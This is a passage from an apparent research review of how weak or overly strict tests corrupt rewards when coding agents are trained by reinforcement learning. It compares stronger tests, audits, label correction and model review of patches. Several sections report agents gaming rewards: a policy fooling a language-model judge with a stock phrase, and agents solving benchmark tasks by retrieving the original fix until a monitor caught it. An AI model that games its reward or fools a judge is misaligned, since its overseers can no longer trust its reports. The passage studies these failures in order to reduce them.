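| Training tasks mastered by step 250 | 40.9% | 29.0% |

The model trained with stronger tests scored higher than the one trained with the original tests at every step where both had a score. At step 200, the gap was at least 3.6 points, or about 17 of 483 tasks. Before training, the model solved 47.4% of tasks under slightly different sampling settings, so the model trained with the original tests seems to have missed around 30% of the possible improvement.

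Liu and colleagues conclude that stronger tests helped more than 150 extra training steps, since the model trained with the original tests had not caught up by step 350. This may exaggerate the benefit, because the extra steps would have helped little if that model peaked early. In their main run, which used the same 4B model on different tasks, the score peaked at step 250 and fell by 8.6 points over the next 200 steps.

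A task counts as mastered, and is dropped from training, the first time all eight attempts pass. By step 250, the model trained with the original tests had about 580 more tasks counted as mastered than the model trained with stronger tests, yet it did worse on new tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to false passes, meaning attempts that passed without fixing the bug. In an appendix, they caution that the two models had learned from different rewards by then and were no longer writing the same patches. The 12-point gap therefore combines the effect of stricter scoring with any real difference between the models.

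The evidence for the gain is also limited to one run with each set of tests, on one benchmark. Liu and colleagues did not confirm that the stronger tests rejected the earlier wrong patches, so the number of false passes removed is unknown. The researchers later checked for these rejections on 20 tasks but did not train on the results.

### The SWE-Gym runs: added tests on 143 of 512 tasks

Zhang and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, on a smaller set of tasks. They call this set Clean, and it consists of the 512 SWE-Gym tasks from their audit of false passes. The model had never solved 77 of these tasks in eight attempts, and had solved the other 435 sometimes but not always. A second set, Clean+FP, adds the 493 new tests to the same tasks.

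Each run had 80 steps, with 16 tasks per step and eight attempts per task, for a total of 10,240 attempts, or two and a half passes through the training set. An agent could make up to 80 tool calls per attempt. The researchers used the Dr. GRPO variant with a small KL penalty. Every set had three runs with different random seeds, and runs with the same seed saw the tasks in the same order.

Every ten training steps, the researchers scored the model on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and they kept the highest-scoring version from each run. They then tested that version on 397 other tasks from the same benchmark and on 638 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with more programming languages. None of these tasks came from projects in the training set.

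| | SWE-bench Verified, Clean | SWE-bench Verified, Clean+FP | SWE-bench Pro, Clean | SWE-bench Pro, Clean+FP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 63.8% | 63.0% | 57.4% | 55.6% |
| Seed 2 | 61.7% | 61.4% | 54.8% | 54.9% |
| Seed 3 | 62.3% | 63.3% | 56.5% | 61.6% |
| Average | 62.6% | 62.6% | 56.2% | 57.3% |

Before training, the model scored 57.2% on SWE-bench Verified and 53.8% on SWE-bench Pro, so it learned from both sets. The new tests lowered the average score by 0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and raised it by 1.1 points on SWE-bench Pro. The third seed accounts for all of the gain on SWE-bench Pro.

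As Zhang and colleagues point out, three seeds are too few to establish that the tests had no effect. On SWE-bench Verified, the three differences are close together and give a 95% interval of about −2.3 to +2.3 points, which would exclude a gain as large as the one in *Arctic-SWE*. On SWE-bench Pro, the interval is wider, from about −8 to +10 points, so the experiment could have missed a larger effect there.

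Both benchmarks also score patches with their original tests, so their scores may not reflect a reduction in false passes. Zhang and colleagues therefore also looked for a change in the training patches.

### Re-grading old patches

On the 143 tasks with new tests, agents trained on Clean+FP earned about 13 points less reward than agents trained on Clean. This could happen even if both sets of agents wrote the same patches, because the new tests reject some patches that the old ones accept. If the agents had learned to avoid the mistakes that the new tests catch, they would have regained some of the lost reward.

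To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues ran the new tests on patches from the Clean runs, whose agents had never received a reward from those tests. Suppose 70% of these agents' attempts pass the old tests, and the new tests reject 19% of the passing patches. The agents would then score 70% × 0.81, or about 57%, under the new tests. If agents trained with the new tests also score 57%, the new tests have changed only the scoring. If they score 65%, the extra 8 points come from wrong patches they have learned to avoid.

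The total difference in reward is the sum of two parts:

The difference between the results of Clean+FP agents with the new tests and Clean agents with the old tests is the sum of two parts. The first is the change in the Clean agents' result when the new tests replace the old ones. The second is the difference between Clean+FP agents and Clean agents when both have the new tests.

The first part on the right is the effect of stricter scoring, and the second is the change in the agents. Zhang and colleagues estimated both for two of the three seeds:

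| | Stricter scoring | Change in the agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | −13.2 points | +0.4 points | −12.8 points |
| Seed 2 | −14.5 points | +1.8 points | −12.7 points |

Almost all of the lost reward came from stricter scoring. The agents had adapted by at most two points on the tasks where the new tests applied, so they probably hadn't learned much more about avoiding such mistakes on unfamiliar tasks.

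The estimate uses only half of the Clean agents' passing patches, because the other half was used to select the tests. It assumes that the two halves are alike. Two seeds are also too few to tell whether the agents' small improvement is real.

The agents may have responded weakly partly because they had little chance to learn. Each task came up only two or three times in a run, and a mistake like ignoring `into` rarely recurs on other tasks. The agents could still have learned a general habit, such as checking that old features work after a change, but many wrong patches kept earning rewards without it. The new tests caught 25% of a sample of false passes from the Clean runs. More than half of the sample came from tasks with no new tests, and the new tests missed about half of the rest.

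### Why the two studies disagree

No other study from 2026 appears to have trained the same agent on the same repository tasks with both original and stronger tests. The closest, *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), left the hidden tests unchanged but had the agent submit its own test with each patch, giving it extra reward if the test rejected wrong variants of the patch. This training raised the agent's first-attempt solve rate on held-out SWE-bench Verified tasks from 35.2% to 43.0%. On a fixed set of patches, the share of wrong ones that its tests rejected rose from 73% to 87%. Training that rewarded only correct patches improved the agent's tests about a third as much.

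However, the extra reward cannot correct a false pass. Mohsin and colleagues count a variant as wrong only if the hidden tests reject it, so the agent earns nothing for catching a mistake that those tests miss. In addition, a patch that passes the hidden tests always earns more than one that fails.

That leaves *Arctic-SWE* and the SWE-Gym study, which differ in many ways besides their results:

| | Arctic-SWE | SWE-Gym study |
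|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
| Training tasks | 4,889 | 512 |
| How the researchers chose the tasks | An audit had found the tests too weak | An audit had removed tasks whose tests rejected correct patches |
| Tasks with stronger tests | Nearly all | 143 (28%) |
| Mistakes the new tests can catch | Incomplete fixes and regressions | Regressions only |
| Runs with each set of tests | 1 | 3 |
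| Training steps | At least 350 | 80 |
| Gain on SWE-bench Verified | At least 3.6 points at step 200 | −0.1 points |

The share of tasks with stronger tests is probably the most important difference. In the SWE-Gym runs, the new tests lowered the reward by about 13 points on the 28% of tasks that had them, so they changed the reward of only about 4 in 100 attempts across the training set. Based on the sample of passing patches, they would have reduced the share of false passes from 29% to roughly 23%, so the experiment compared two training sets that both had many false passes.

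Liu and colleagues focused on tasks with weak tests, which made up 30% of those they had examined. A team that strengthened the tests of an ordinary collection would therefore change about the same share of tasks as Zhang and colleagues did, and might gain much less than 3.6 points.

The two sets of new tests also catch different mistakes. All 493 tests in the SWE-Gym study pass on the old code, so they can only detect patches that break something. In *Arctic-SWE*, nearly four in five of the added tests fail on the old code, so they check whether the patch does what the issue calls for. Rewarding an agent for passing these tests gives it an incentive to complete the requested change. That should raise its scores on a benchmark that mainly tests for the fix, whereas learning to avoid obscure regressions might not.

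Chance could explain part of the disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues repeated runs on the same training set, the SWE-bench Verified scores typically differed from their average by 1 to 2 points. If the *Arctic-SWE* runs varied as much, two single runs could differ by 3.6 points even if the tests had no effect, though this would be fairly unlikely. The steady lead is weaker evidence against chance than it might seem, because successive scores from one run are not independent. Liu and colleagues treat differences below about 2 points as ordinary variation between runs.

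The effect of model size is harder to judge. A larger share of a weaker model's passing patches is probably wrong, so the 4B model may have had more to gain from better tests. Liu and colleagues also trained a 9B model with the strengthened tasks added to their main training set. Its best score was 65.7%, compared with 63.8% without those tasks, but they also changed two other training settings and don't attribute the difference to any one change.

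The longer training in *Arctic-SWE* may have given habits more time to form. When Zhang and colleagues compared Clean with the original SWE-Gym tasks, the scores stayed close until step 40, so an 80-step run may be too short to show a slow effect. But in *Arctic-SWE*, training with the stronger tests gave higher scores from the first comparison onwards. If that comparison was at step 50, as the paper's usual schedule suggests, 80 steps would be enough to show the effect.

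Dropping a task once all eight attempts pass may also have increased the gain. With weak tests, those eight passes can include several wrong patches, and the agent never sees the task again. Stronger tests reject the wrong patches and keep the task in training, where a later group of attempts may contain both passes and failures, which the agent can learn from. Zhang and colleagues describe no such rule, and their agents returned to each task two or three times regardless of the results.

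### An experiment that could decide

The most informative next step would be to repeat the *Arctic-SWE* comparison with more runs and a third version of the reward. All runs would use the same 4B model and the same 4,889 tasks, and would keep every task in training for 350 steps. They would differ only in the tests:

- original tests on every task
- stronger tests on a random 28% of tasks, as in the SWE-Gym study
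- stronger tests on every task.

If the third version were no better than the first, the original gain was probably due to chance or to the rule for dropping tasks. If strengthening the tests on every task gave a clear gain but strengthening them on 28% of tasks gave almost none, that would mean the SWE-Gym study changed too few tasks to see an effect. Scores from the first 80 steps would show whether its runs were also too short. If both versions with stronger tests did well from early on, the remaining possible explanations would be model size and the kind of mistake the tests catch. Repeating the experiment with a 9B model would check the first, and adding only tests that pass on the old code would check the second.

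If runs varied as much as in the SWE-Gym study, about five runs of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a 3.6-point gain. Detecting a 2-point gain would take about twelve runs of each. Liu and colleagues report that a 500-step run took about 70 hours, so fifteen 350-step runs would take about a month on one machine with eight GPUs.

The researchers should also re-grade the patches from the runs that used the original tests, as Zhang and colleagues did. This would show how many of the 580 extra mastered tasks depended on false passes, and whether agents trained with stronger tests learned to write better patches for the same tasks.

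## Filtering or correcting labels without writing new tests

Writing stronger tests is slow. For *Arctic-SWE*, an AI agent typically needed about 30 turns to strengthen the tests of a single task, and in the SWE-Gym study, 81 tasks with false passes got no new tests. A team can instead keep the existing tests and drop some tasks, correct the labels statistically, or have a model review the patches that pass. Most of these options handle false fails better than false passes.

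### Dropping tasks that the model never solves

The easiest filter to apply uses attempts the team has already made. If a model fails a task every time, the team assumes the task is too hard or broken and drops it without having to look at the tests.

Zhang and colleagues compared this filter with an audit, using three training sets of 512 SWE-Gym tasks:

- Orig contains original tasks. Their 9B model had never solved 77 of them in eight attempts and had sometimes solved the other 435.
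- Orig+Filter replaces those 77 tasks with others that the model sometimes solved.
- Clean contains audited tasks, with the same numbers of never-solved and sometimes-solved tasks as Orig. It is also the set to which they later added tests against false passes.

In Orig, the audit found 142 tasks whose tests reject correct patches and whose descriptions it could not repair. Dropping every task that the model had never solved would have removed 57 of them (40%), but only about 4% of their training signal. This is because GRPO learns only from groups that contain both passes and failures, and never-solved tasks rarely produce such groups. During three training runs on Orig, the 142 faulty tasks produced 482 of these groups, and only 21 came from the 57 never-solved tasks.

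Training on the remaining faulty tasks can teach a model the wrong behavior. The researchers removed the disputed checks from the tests for 20 of these tasks and reran the patches that had failed. About 30% then passed.

The held-out scores, averaged over three runs per training set, show no clear benefit from the filter:

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain over the starting model |
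|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Orig | 60.2% | 53.5% | 1.4 points |
| Orig+Filter | 61.3% | 51.4% | 0.9 points |
| Clean | 62.6% | 56.2% | 3.9 points |

The Orig+Filter average is lowered by one bad run, which ended 5.7 points below the starting model on SWE-bench Pro. Without that run, the average gain would be 2.3 points, more than Orig's. The experiment therefore does not show a benefit, but it cannot rule out a small one. Liu and colleagues tried a similar rule on R2E-Gym, dropping a task after three groups in a row without a pass. Their model averaged 53.2% on SWE-bench Verified with the rule and 53.9% without it, a difference well within the usual variation between runs.

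The filter saves computing time. In the SWE-Gym runs, it cut the share of groups with no successful attempt from 20.7% to 8.3%. But it also discards tasks that are hard rather than faulty. The never-solved tasks in Clean had passed the audit, and the model began to solve some of them during training. It earned a reward on 7.6% of attempts at these tasks, compared with 0.8% on the faulty never-solved tasks in Orig.

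Filtering by pass rate cannot detect false passes, because a wrong patch that passes raises the pass rate as much as a correct one.

False passes can make the filter keep a task that the model cannot solve. Suppose all eight of a model's patches for a task are wrong. Strict tests would reject them all, and the filter would drop the task. If weak tests accepted two of them, the task would look partly solvable and stay in the training set. Among tasks the model cannot solve, the filter therefore keeps the ones with weak tests. A different cut-off would probably not help much, since false passes were common at every pass rate in the SWE-Gym audit.

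### Auditing tasks, then removing or repairing them

To find false fails, Zhang and colleagues had Claude and GPT models read every check in the fail-to-pass tests. If either model flagged a check as possibly rejecting a correct patch, AI agents wrote patches that followed the issue but differed from the gold patch on the detail being checked, then ran the tests on them. The task counted as faulty if the tests rejected such a patch and the model that wrote it judged the patch a reasonable reading of the issue. When the models' ratings differed, the models reviewed each other's patches and debated the case.

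By this standard, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) had tests that reject correct patches. Some of these tasks needed only a clearer description, such as the moto task that required an exact error message. The researchers repaired 184 tasks by adding the missing requirement and removed the rest. The audit cost at least $1.30 per task in model use, not counting the GPT agents' work.

Two of the researchers also judged a sample of checks by hand. They agreed that 33 of 45 flagged checks required something that neither the issue nor the repository settled. Among 30 checks that the audit had not flagged, one researcher found three with this problem and the other found one.

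Models trained on Clean scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than models trained on Orig. Every Clean run had a larger average gain across the two benchmarks than every Orig run. With three runs each, a 95% interval for the average difference is about 0.2 to 5 points, so the benefit is probably real but its size is uncertain.

This gain comes mainly from dealing with false fails, since the audit that produced Clean did not check for false passes. The 26% share of false passes reported earlier was measured on Clean, so models trained on it did better even though many of their rewards still went to wrong patches. Adding tests that caught some of those patches brought no detectable further gain.

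Removing tasks also works better for false fails than for false passes. A task whose tests reject most correct patches is of little use, but a task with one false pass may also have several correct patches. Removing every Clean task with a confirmed false pass would discard 224 of the 432 tasks that had any passing patch.

Liu and colleagues used an agent to find tasks whose tests accepted wrong patches or rejected correct ones. Besides the plausible wrong patches described earlier, the agent wrote correct patches that differed from the developers' fix and checked whether the tests rejected them. Of 17,861 tasks, it discarded 30.0% because the tests accepted a wrong patch and 17.6% because they rejected a correct one. It discarded another 10% because the developers' fix did not fully resolve the issue or the tests checked something else. This left 7,500 tasks, including 1,233 whose issues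 the agent had rewritten to state what the tests require.

They then trained a 4B model on the 7,500 accepted tasks and, separately, on 7,500 tasks that had passed the usual admission check, nearly all of which the audit had rejected. Both sets had the same mix of source collections. There were too few rejected R2E-Gym tasks to match that mix, so 657 tasks in the second set were accepted ones with their original issues. The model trained on accepted tasks scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at all five training steps where both models had a score.

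The comparison exaggerates the effect of filtering an ordinary collection, because rejected tasks made up over 90% of the second set, compared with 58% of the tasks before filtering. Each set also had only one run.

The result also doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing false passes. Judging by the reasons for rejection in each collection, about half of the tasks in the second set had tests that accept wrong patches, and about a quarter had tests that reject correct ones. The training records suggest that false fails had a large effect. The model counted as having mastered a task if all eight attempts passed on at least one occasion. By step 250, it had mastered 35.3% of the accepted tasks but only 23.8% of the tasks in the second set. Weak tests should make tasks easier to master, as they did when the researchers trained on the same tasks with the original tests and with stronger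 ones. Something in the second set must have outweighed this effect, perhaps tests that rejected correct patches, unclear issues or harder bugs.

An audit would take fewer resources if a model inspected each task without writing trial patches. For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team built a judge that explores the repository and can run commands. It decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. The best version received examples and the gold patch, and took the majority of three votes. Against human labels, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 91% for clarity and 81% for whether the tests matched the instructions.

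The team used this judge to filter the training tasks of an internal model. Reinforcement learning on the filtered tasks gave better results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and about the same result on SWE-bench Verified. Because the judge checks for several faults at once, the gains can't be attributed specifically to fewer false passes. The tasks the model never solved also included many more low-quality ones, in line with the SWE-Gym audit.

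Inspection is better suited to finding tests that demand too much than tests that accept wrong patches. A reader can see that a test requires an error message the issue doesn't mention, but to spot a missing check, the reader has to imagine a wrong patch that would pass. Liu and colleagues point out that the quality filters behind SWE-rebench and Scale-SWE look for excessive demands but don't check whether a wrong patch would pass. In Scale-SWE, a model writes the issue from the tests, so that the issue mentions what they check. Only 11.8% of its accepted tasks needed a rewritten issue, compared with 26.6% in SWE-rebench V2. Yet of the three collections in the audit, Scale-SWE had the largest share of tasks whose tests accepted a wrong patch.

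### Correcting labels for known error rates

A team can also keep every task and adjust the labels for how often the tests are wrong. Let y be the test result, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. As before, f is the false-pass rate and b is the false-fail rate. The corrected label should average 1 for correct patches and 0 for wrong ones. If a pass gets the value u and a failure gets v, this requires

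(1 − b)u + bv = 1

fu + (1 − f)v = 0.

The first line averages over the test results of a correct patch, and the second does the same for a wrong one. The solution can be written as a single formula:

corrected label = (y − f) / (1 − f − b).

Suppose 20% of wrong patches pass (f = 0.2) and 10% of correct patches fail (b = 0.1). The corrected label is then 0.8 / 0.7 = 1.14 for a pass and −0.2 / 0.7 = −0.29 for a failure. Correct patches pass 90% of the time, so their corrected labels average 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1. The corrected labels of wrong patches average 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0. A single corrected label is still inaccurate, but the errors cancel over many patches if they are random.

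The idea comes from supervised learning with noisy labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* applied it to reinforcement learning by estimating a table of error probabilities and using the table to compute unbiased rewards.

For a verifier, a team can apply the formula to the scores after ordinary training. A score of 0.55 becomes (0.55 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.5, so the cutoff for accepting a patch rises from 0.5 to 0.55. Training directly on the corrected labels gives the same result in theory but is riskier. With a label of 1.14, the cross-entropy loss falls without limit as the score approaches 1, so a verifier can keep lowering its loss by memorising its examples.

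In GRPO, the correction by itself has no effect. It subtracts the same number from every reward in a group and divides the result by another, and GRPO's normalisation cancels both steps. For a group with four passes and four failures, the corrected rewards are 1.14 for a pass and −0.29 for a failure, with a mean of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The advantages are (1.14 − 0.43) / 0.71 = +1 and (−0.29 − 0.43) / 0.71 = −1, the same as without the correction.

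*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) therefore also corrects the standard deviation. It estimates how much the rewards would vary if every label were right, and divides by that instead. In the group above, about 43% of the attempts are probably correct, so the true standard deviation is about 0.49 and the advantages become +1.44 and −1.44. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so correcting the labels is enough, and doing so makes every advantage 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 times larger.

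They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems and flipped rewards at random with exactly these error rates:

| Reward | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|
| True labels | 78.4% |
| Noisy labels | 75.7% |
| Noisy labels, corrected | 75.4% |
| Noisy labels and standard deviation, both corrected | 77.9% |

The full correction recovered most of the loss. Other tests used rewards from trained reward models whose error rates the researchers had estimated on a fifth of the training problems. With Dr. GRPO, accuracy rose by 2.3 to 6.7 points. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

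Some of these differences may be due to chance. The researchers show that correcting only the labels should leave GRPO's training unchanged. Yet with one of the reward models, the score was 76.5% without this correction and 72.8% with it. Unless the two runs differed in some other way, chance alone can change the score by almost four points, more than the 2.7 points that the full correction gained with that model.

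The correction may also work partly by making the updates larger. When all problems share one pair of error rates, the Dr. GRPO version multiplies every advantage by the same number, which is much like raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty. This could explain why one model scored 71.0% with corrected noisy rewards and 65.7% with true ones. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation.

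*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections. The backward correction uses both error rates to give an unbiased estimate of the gradient. The forward correction needs only the false-fail rate, b, and is meant to preserve the direction of the update but not its size. For example, suppose each pass has a weight of b and each failure a weight of −(1 − b). If b is 0.1, a correct patch's average weight is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. If the false-pass rate, f, is 0.2, a wrong patch's average weight is 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.7. Training then makes wrong patches less likely and, on average, leaves correct ones alone. A different f would change only the size of the push against wrong patches.

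Cai and colleagues estimate the false-fail rate during training by rechecking answers that a rule-based checker rejected with a small language model. In *Checking the Checkers*, the forward correction raised a mathematics score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected correct answers in certain formats. The gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points with the errors of real checkers.

None of these corrections can separate an incomplete patch from a complete one if both always pass. In the earlier example where every incomplete fix passes and a fifth of the wrong patches are incomplete fixes, f is 0.2 and b is 0:

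| Kind of patch | Test result | Corrected label | Label it should have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete fix | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Incomplete fix | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Failed attempt | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

The corrected labels of all wrong patches still average 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0, so the correction is unbiased on average over wrong patches. But every incomplete fix gets the same label as a complete one, however many examples the team collects. Using the true error rate for incomplete fixes wouldn't help, because f is 1 for them and the formula would divide by zero. Tests that accept both complete and incomplete fixes can't distinguish them.

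A separate error rate for each task would not help either, because all the passing patches in a group would still get the same value. It could even do harm. If the tests for one task accept every correct patch and 80% of wrong ones, the Dr. GRPO version multiplies all the advantages for that task by 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5, so when the same incomplete fix passes every time, training reinforces it five times as strongly.

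*Checking the Checkers* reports that the forward correction failed on persistent errors, where the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes. It failed even with the true error rates. Nobody had tried either kind of correction on false passes that a policy can learn to produce.

The rates are also hard to estimate. El Mansouri and colleagues made their wrong examples by changing numbers in correct answers and adding bugs to correct programs. Doing the same with patches would probably underestimate the false-pass rate, because tests catch crude bugs more easily than plausible but incomplete fixes. A better estimate requires auditing the policy's own patches, which already identifies some of the patches that need new labels.

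### Having a model review passing patches

A team can have a language model review every patch that passes the tests and count a patch as a success only if the model also accepts it. Unlike a statistical correction, this can give two passing patches different labels. For example, the model might reject one of them because it ignores `into`.

To find wrong patches that passed weak tests, a reviewer has to check the passes. Some systems for mathematics review the failures instead. *TinyV* (2025) adds a small model to a rule-based checker to find correct answers that the checker rejected. According to *Checking the Checkers*, 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected answers in the TinyV study were correct, and the method improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points while making each training step only 6% longer. But TinyV can't remove a false pass, and it adds one whenever the small model accepts a wrong answer.

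How many patches a review rejects depends heavily on the reviewer. In the SWE-Gym audit by Zhang and colleagues, two models reviewed the same 1,854 passing patches, so we can compare several rules:

| Rule for rejecting a passing patch | Patches rejected | Share of passes |
|---|---|---|
| Either model labels it incorrect | 1,137 | 61% |
| GPT labels it incorrect | 1,088 | 59% |
| Claude labels it incorrect | 705 | 38% |
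| Both label it incorrect | 656 | 35% |
| Both label it incorrect and a script confirms the error | 484 | 26% |

The true number of wrong patches is unknown, so the table can't show which rule is best. But a team that used GPT alone would reject more than twice as many patches as one that required both models and a script.

Wrongly rejecting correct patches can cancel the benefit of a review. Suppose the tests accept every correct patch and 21% of wrong ones, as estimated for SWE-Gym, and a reviewer then catches 70% of the false passes but also rejects 15% of the correct patches. The false-pass rate falls from 21% to about 6%, while the false-fail rate rises from 0 to 15%. The true-pass rate minus the false-pass rate stays at 0.79, and this difference determines how fast GRPO learns when errors are random. The review therefore helps only if persistent false passes do more harm than the new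 false fails.

The experiments on planted errors in arithmetic suggest that they often do, but the SWE-Gym results suggest the opposite. In SWE-Gym, dealing with false fails raised held-out scores, but catching some of the false passes did not. A cautious team could therefore reject a patch only when a script confirms the error, and accept that more false passes will remain.

The team could also leave doubtful patches out of training instead of relabelling them as failures. In the earlier group of two correct patches, two that ignore `into` and four failures, dropping the two doubtful attempts gives the correct patches an advantage of +1.41 and the failures −0.71. Training then neither encourages nor discourages ignoring the argument. If the reviewer was wrong, the team loses two examples but does not penalize correct work.

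Language models used as judges can also be easy to fool. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a single symbol or a stock opening phrase can make some of them accept a wrong answer. In one mathematics experiment, a policy rewarded by such a judge learned to output "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. This is less dangerous when the judge reviews only patches that have passed the tests, because a policy that fools it completely gets the same reward, with the same false passes, as it would from the tests alone.

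Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more of them. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent ones. A reviewer may also miss the same things as the people who wrote the tests, such as an optional argument that the issue never mentions.

The number of reviews grows with training. A run on Clean had 10,240 attempts over 80 training steps, and about 58% of them passed. Reviewing every pass with two models would take almost 12,000 model calls, not counting any scripts that have to be run. The team could save some calls by reusing the verdict when two patches are identical, or by reviewing only tasks on which a sample has already turned up false passes. A verifier's training data needs to be reviewed only once, because the patches don't change.

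Nobody appears to have trained a coding agent with and without such a review and compared the number of false passes. The closest result, from the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon*, is about cheating. *The Verification Horizon* combined its task filter with a monitor that checks trajectories for behaviour such as retrieving the original fix. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. Reviewing successful attempts can therefore accompany a large change in how an agent works. However, a monitor for cheating is not designed to catch honest mistakes such as ignoring `into`.

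The options compare as follows:

| Remedy | Errors it can remove | Cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop never-solved tasks | Some false fails, most of which hardly affect training; no false passes | Almost nothing, since the attempts already exist | No clear held-out gain in the SWE-Gym runs by Zhang and colleagues |
| Audit tasks, then remove or repair them | False fails; also false passes if the audit tries out wrong patches | At least $1.30 per task in the SWE-Gym audit, plus the loss of many tasks | Gains of 2.4 and 2.7 points over three runs, mainly from dealing with false fails |
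| Correct labels for known error rates | The average effect of random errors; no persistent errors | A sample of patches known to be correct or wrong | Gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming for El Mansouri and colleagues |
| Have a model review passing patches | Some persistent false passes, at the price of new false fails | At least one model call per passing patch | 484 confirmed false passes in the SWE-Gym audit, but no direct test in training |

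## Checking a trained policy for wrong patches that pass

After applying any remedy, a team will want to check whether the trained policy writes fewer wrong patches that pass. The training reward and benchmark score, which the team already has, cannot show this because both come from tests that accept some wrong patches.

### Equal scores, different numbers of correct patches

Suppose policies A and B each pass 60% of a benchmark's tasks, but an audit finds that 12% of A's passing patches and 25% of B's are wrong. If we ignore correct patches that the tests reject, A correctly solves 60% × 0.88 = 52.8% of the tasks and B solves 60% × 0.75 = 45%. Despite their equal benchmark scores, the policies differ by 7.8 points, about twice the gain that Liu and colleagues measured from stronger tests.

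A benchmark can also rank A and B in the wrong order. If B scored 63% with the same false share, it would appear three points better than A but actually solve only 47% of the tasks.

The training reward is even less informative, because it changes with the tests and tasks as well as with the policy. In the SWE-Gym study, Zhang and colleagues compared four training sets. Reward was highest on Orig+Filter, the original tasks minus those never solved, but models trained on that set gained the least on held-out tasks. In the MBPP experiment, weak tests raised the reward by more than eight points without improving the held-out score.

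A held-out score at least comes from new tasks, but the tests for those tasks have gaps too. A policy that has learned to respect optional arguments like `into` scores no higher for it on a benchmark whose tests never check them.

### How far false passes raise benchmark scores

Yu and colleagues rescored the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified with the stronger tests described earlier. The agents had submitted 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). The average score fell by 14.56 points. These are the five agents that had ranked highest:

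| Agent | Score with original tests | Score with stronger tests | Passing patches rejected | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE | 78.8% | 62.2% | 21% | 1 to 5 |
| Live-SWE-agent | 77.4% | 65.4% | 16% | 2 to 1 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 20% | 3 to 8 |
| EPAM AI/Run | 76.8% | 63.8% | 17% | 4 to 3 |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 19% | 5 to 6 |

In one real case, Rovo Dev and EPAM's agent had equal scores, but different shares of their passing patches were wrong. Their new scores differ by 2.6 points, which is only 13 tasks.

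The size of the drop depends on whether the new tests are fair. Yu and colleagues corrected the overly strict tests, but the 53 affected tasks still account for 501 of the 2,184 rejections. Without those tasks, there are 1,683 rejections, about 15% of the passing patches, and the average drop is 11.22 points.

Wang, Pradel and Liu got a lower figure for three earlier agents by counting only patches that were certainly wrong. If the rate they found by manual inspection holds for all 260 patches that behaved differently from the gold patch, about 74 of those are wrong. Another 23 failed only the developers' own tests, which brings the total to about 97 of 877 passing patches, or 11%. They estimate that false passes raised the three agents' scores by 6.4 points on average.

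The true share could be much higher, because most of the inspected patches couldn't be classified as right or wrong. If all the undecided patches were wrong, about 31% of the passes would be false. One undecided patch addresses a crash in the plotting library matplotlib when a program saves a figure for later use. With the agent's patch, the figure loses its link to the drawing surface after loading, whereas the gold patch keeps the link. The issue doesn't ask for either behavior, so a reviewer can't tell whether the agent's patch is wrong or just different.

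### Why benchmark audits find few weak tests

OpenAI audited two benchmarks in 2026 and stopped recommending both, but mostly for other reasons. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% turned out to have serious flaws:

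- 35.5% had tests that required particular implementation details.
- 18.8% had tests for features that the task description did not mention.
- 5.1% had other problems.

Weak tests are not among the main categories, which is unsurprising because the sample consists of tasks that a model often fails. The audit provides strong evidence of false fails but little evidence about false passes.

OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the gold patch or details of the task text for some tasks. This complicates comparisons of false shares, because a recalled gold patch is correct. Memorisation can therefore raise a policy's score and lower its false share even if its passing patches for new bugs are no more likely to be correct.

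OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro but withdrew the recommendation in July. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The agents and researcher labeled 4.1% of all tasks as having tests that check too little. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of all tasks.

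Yu and colleagues found gaps in far more of the tests. They strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and on 97 of them (65%) the new tests rejected at least one patch that had passed the original tests. The figures are not directly comparable, because Yu and colleagues chose only tasks that some agent had passed and counted a task if even one patch was rejected. But they also ran patches against the new tests, which can reveal gaps that a reviewer reading the original tests would miss.

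*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. It removed 33 for insufficient tests and added a check to one more. The tests for one removed task covered only the error handling of a new cache, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would pass.

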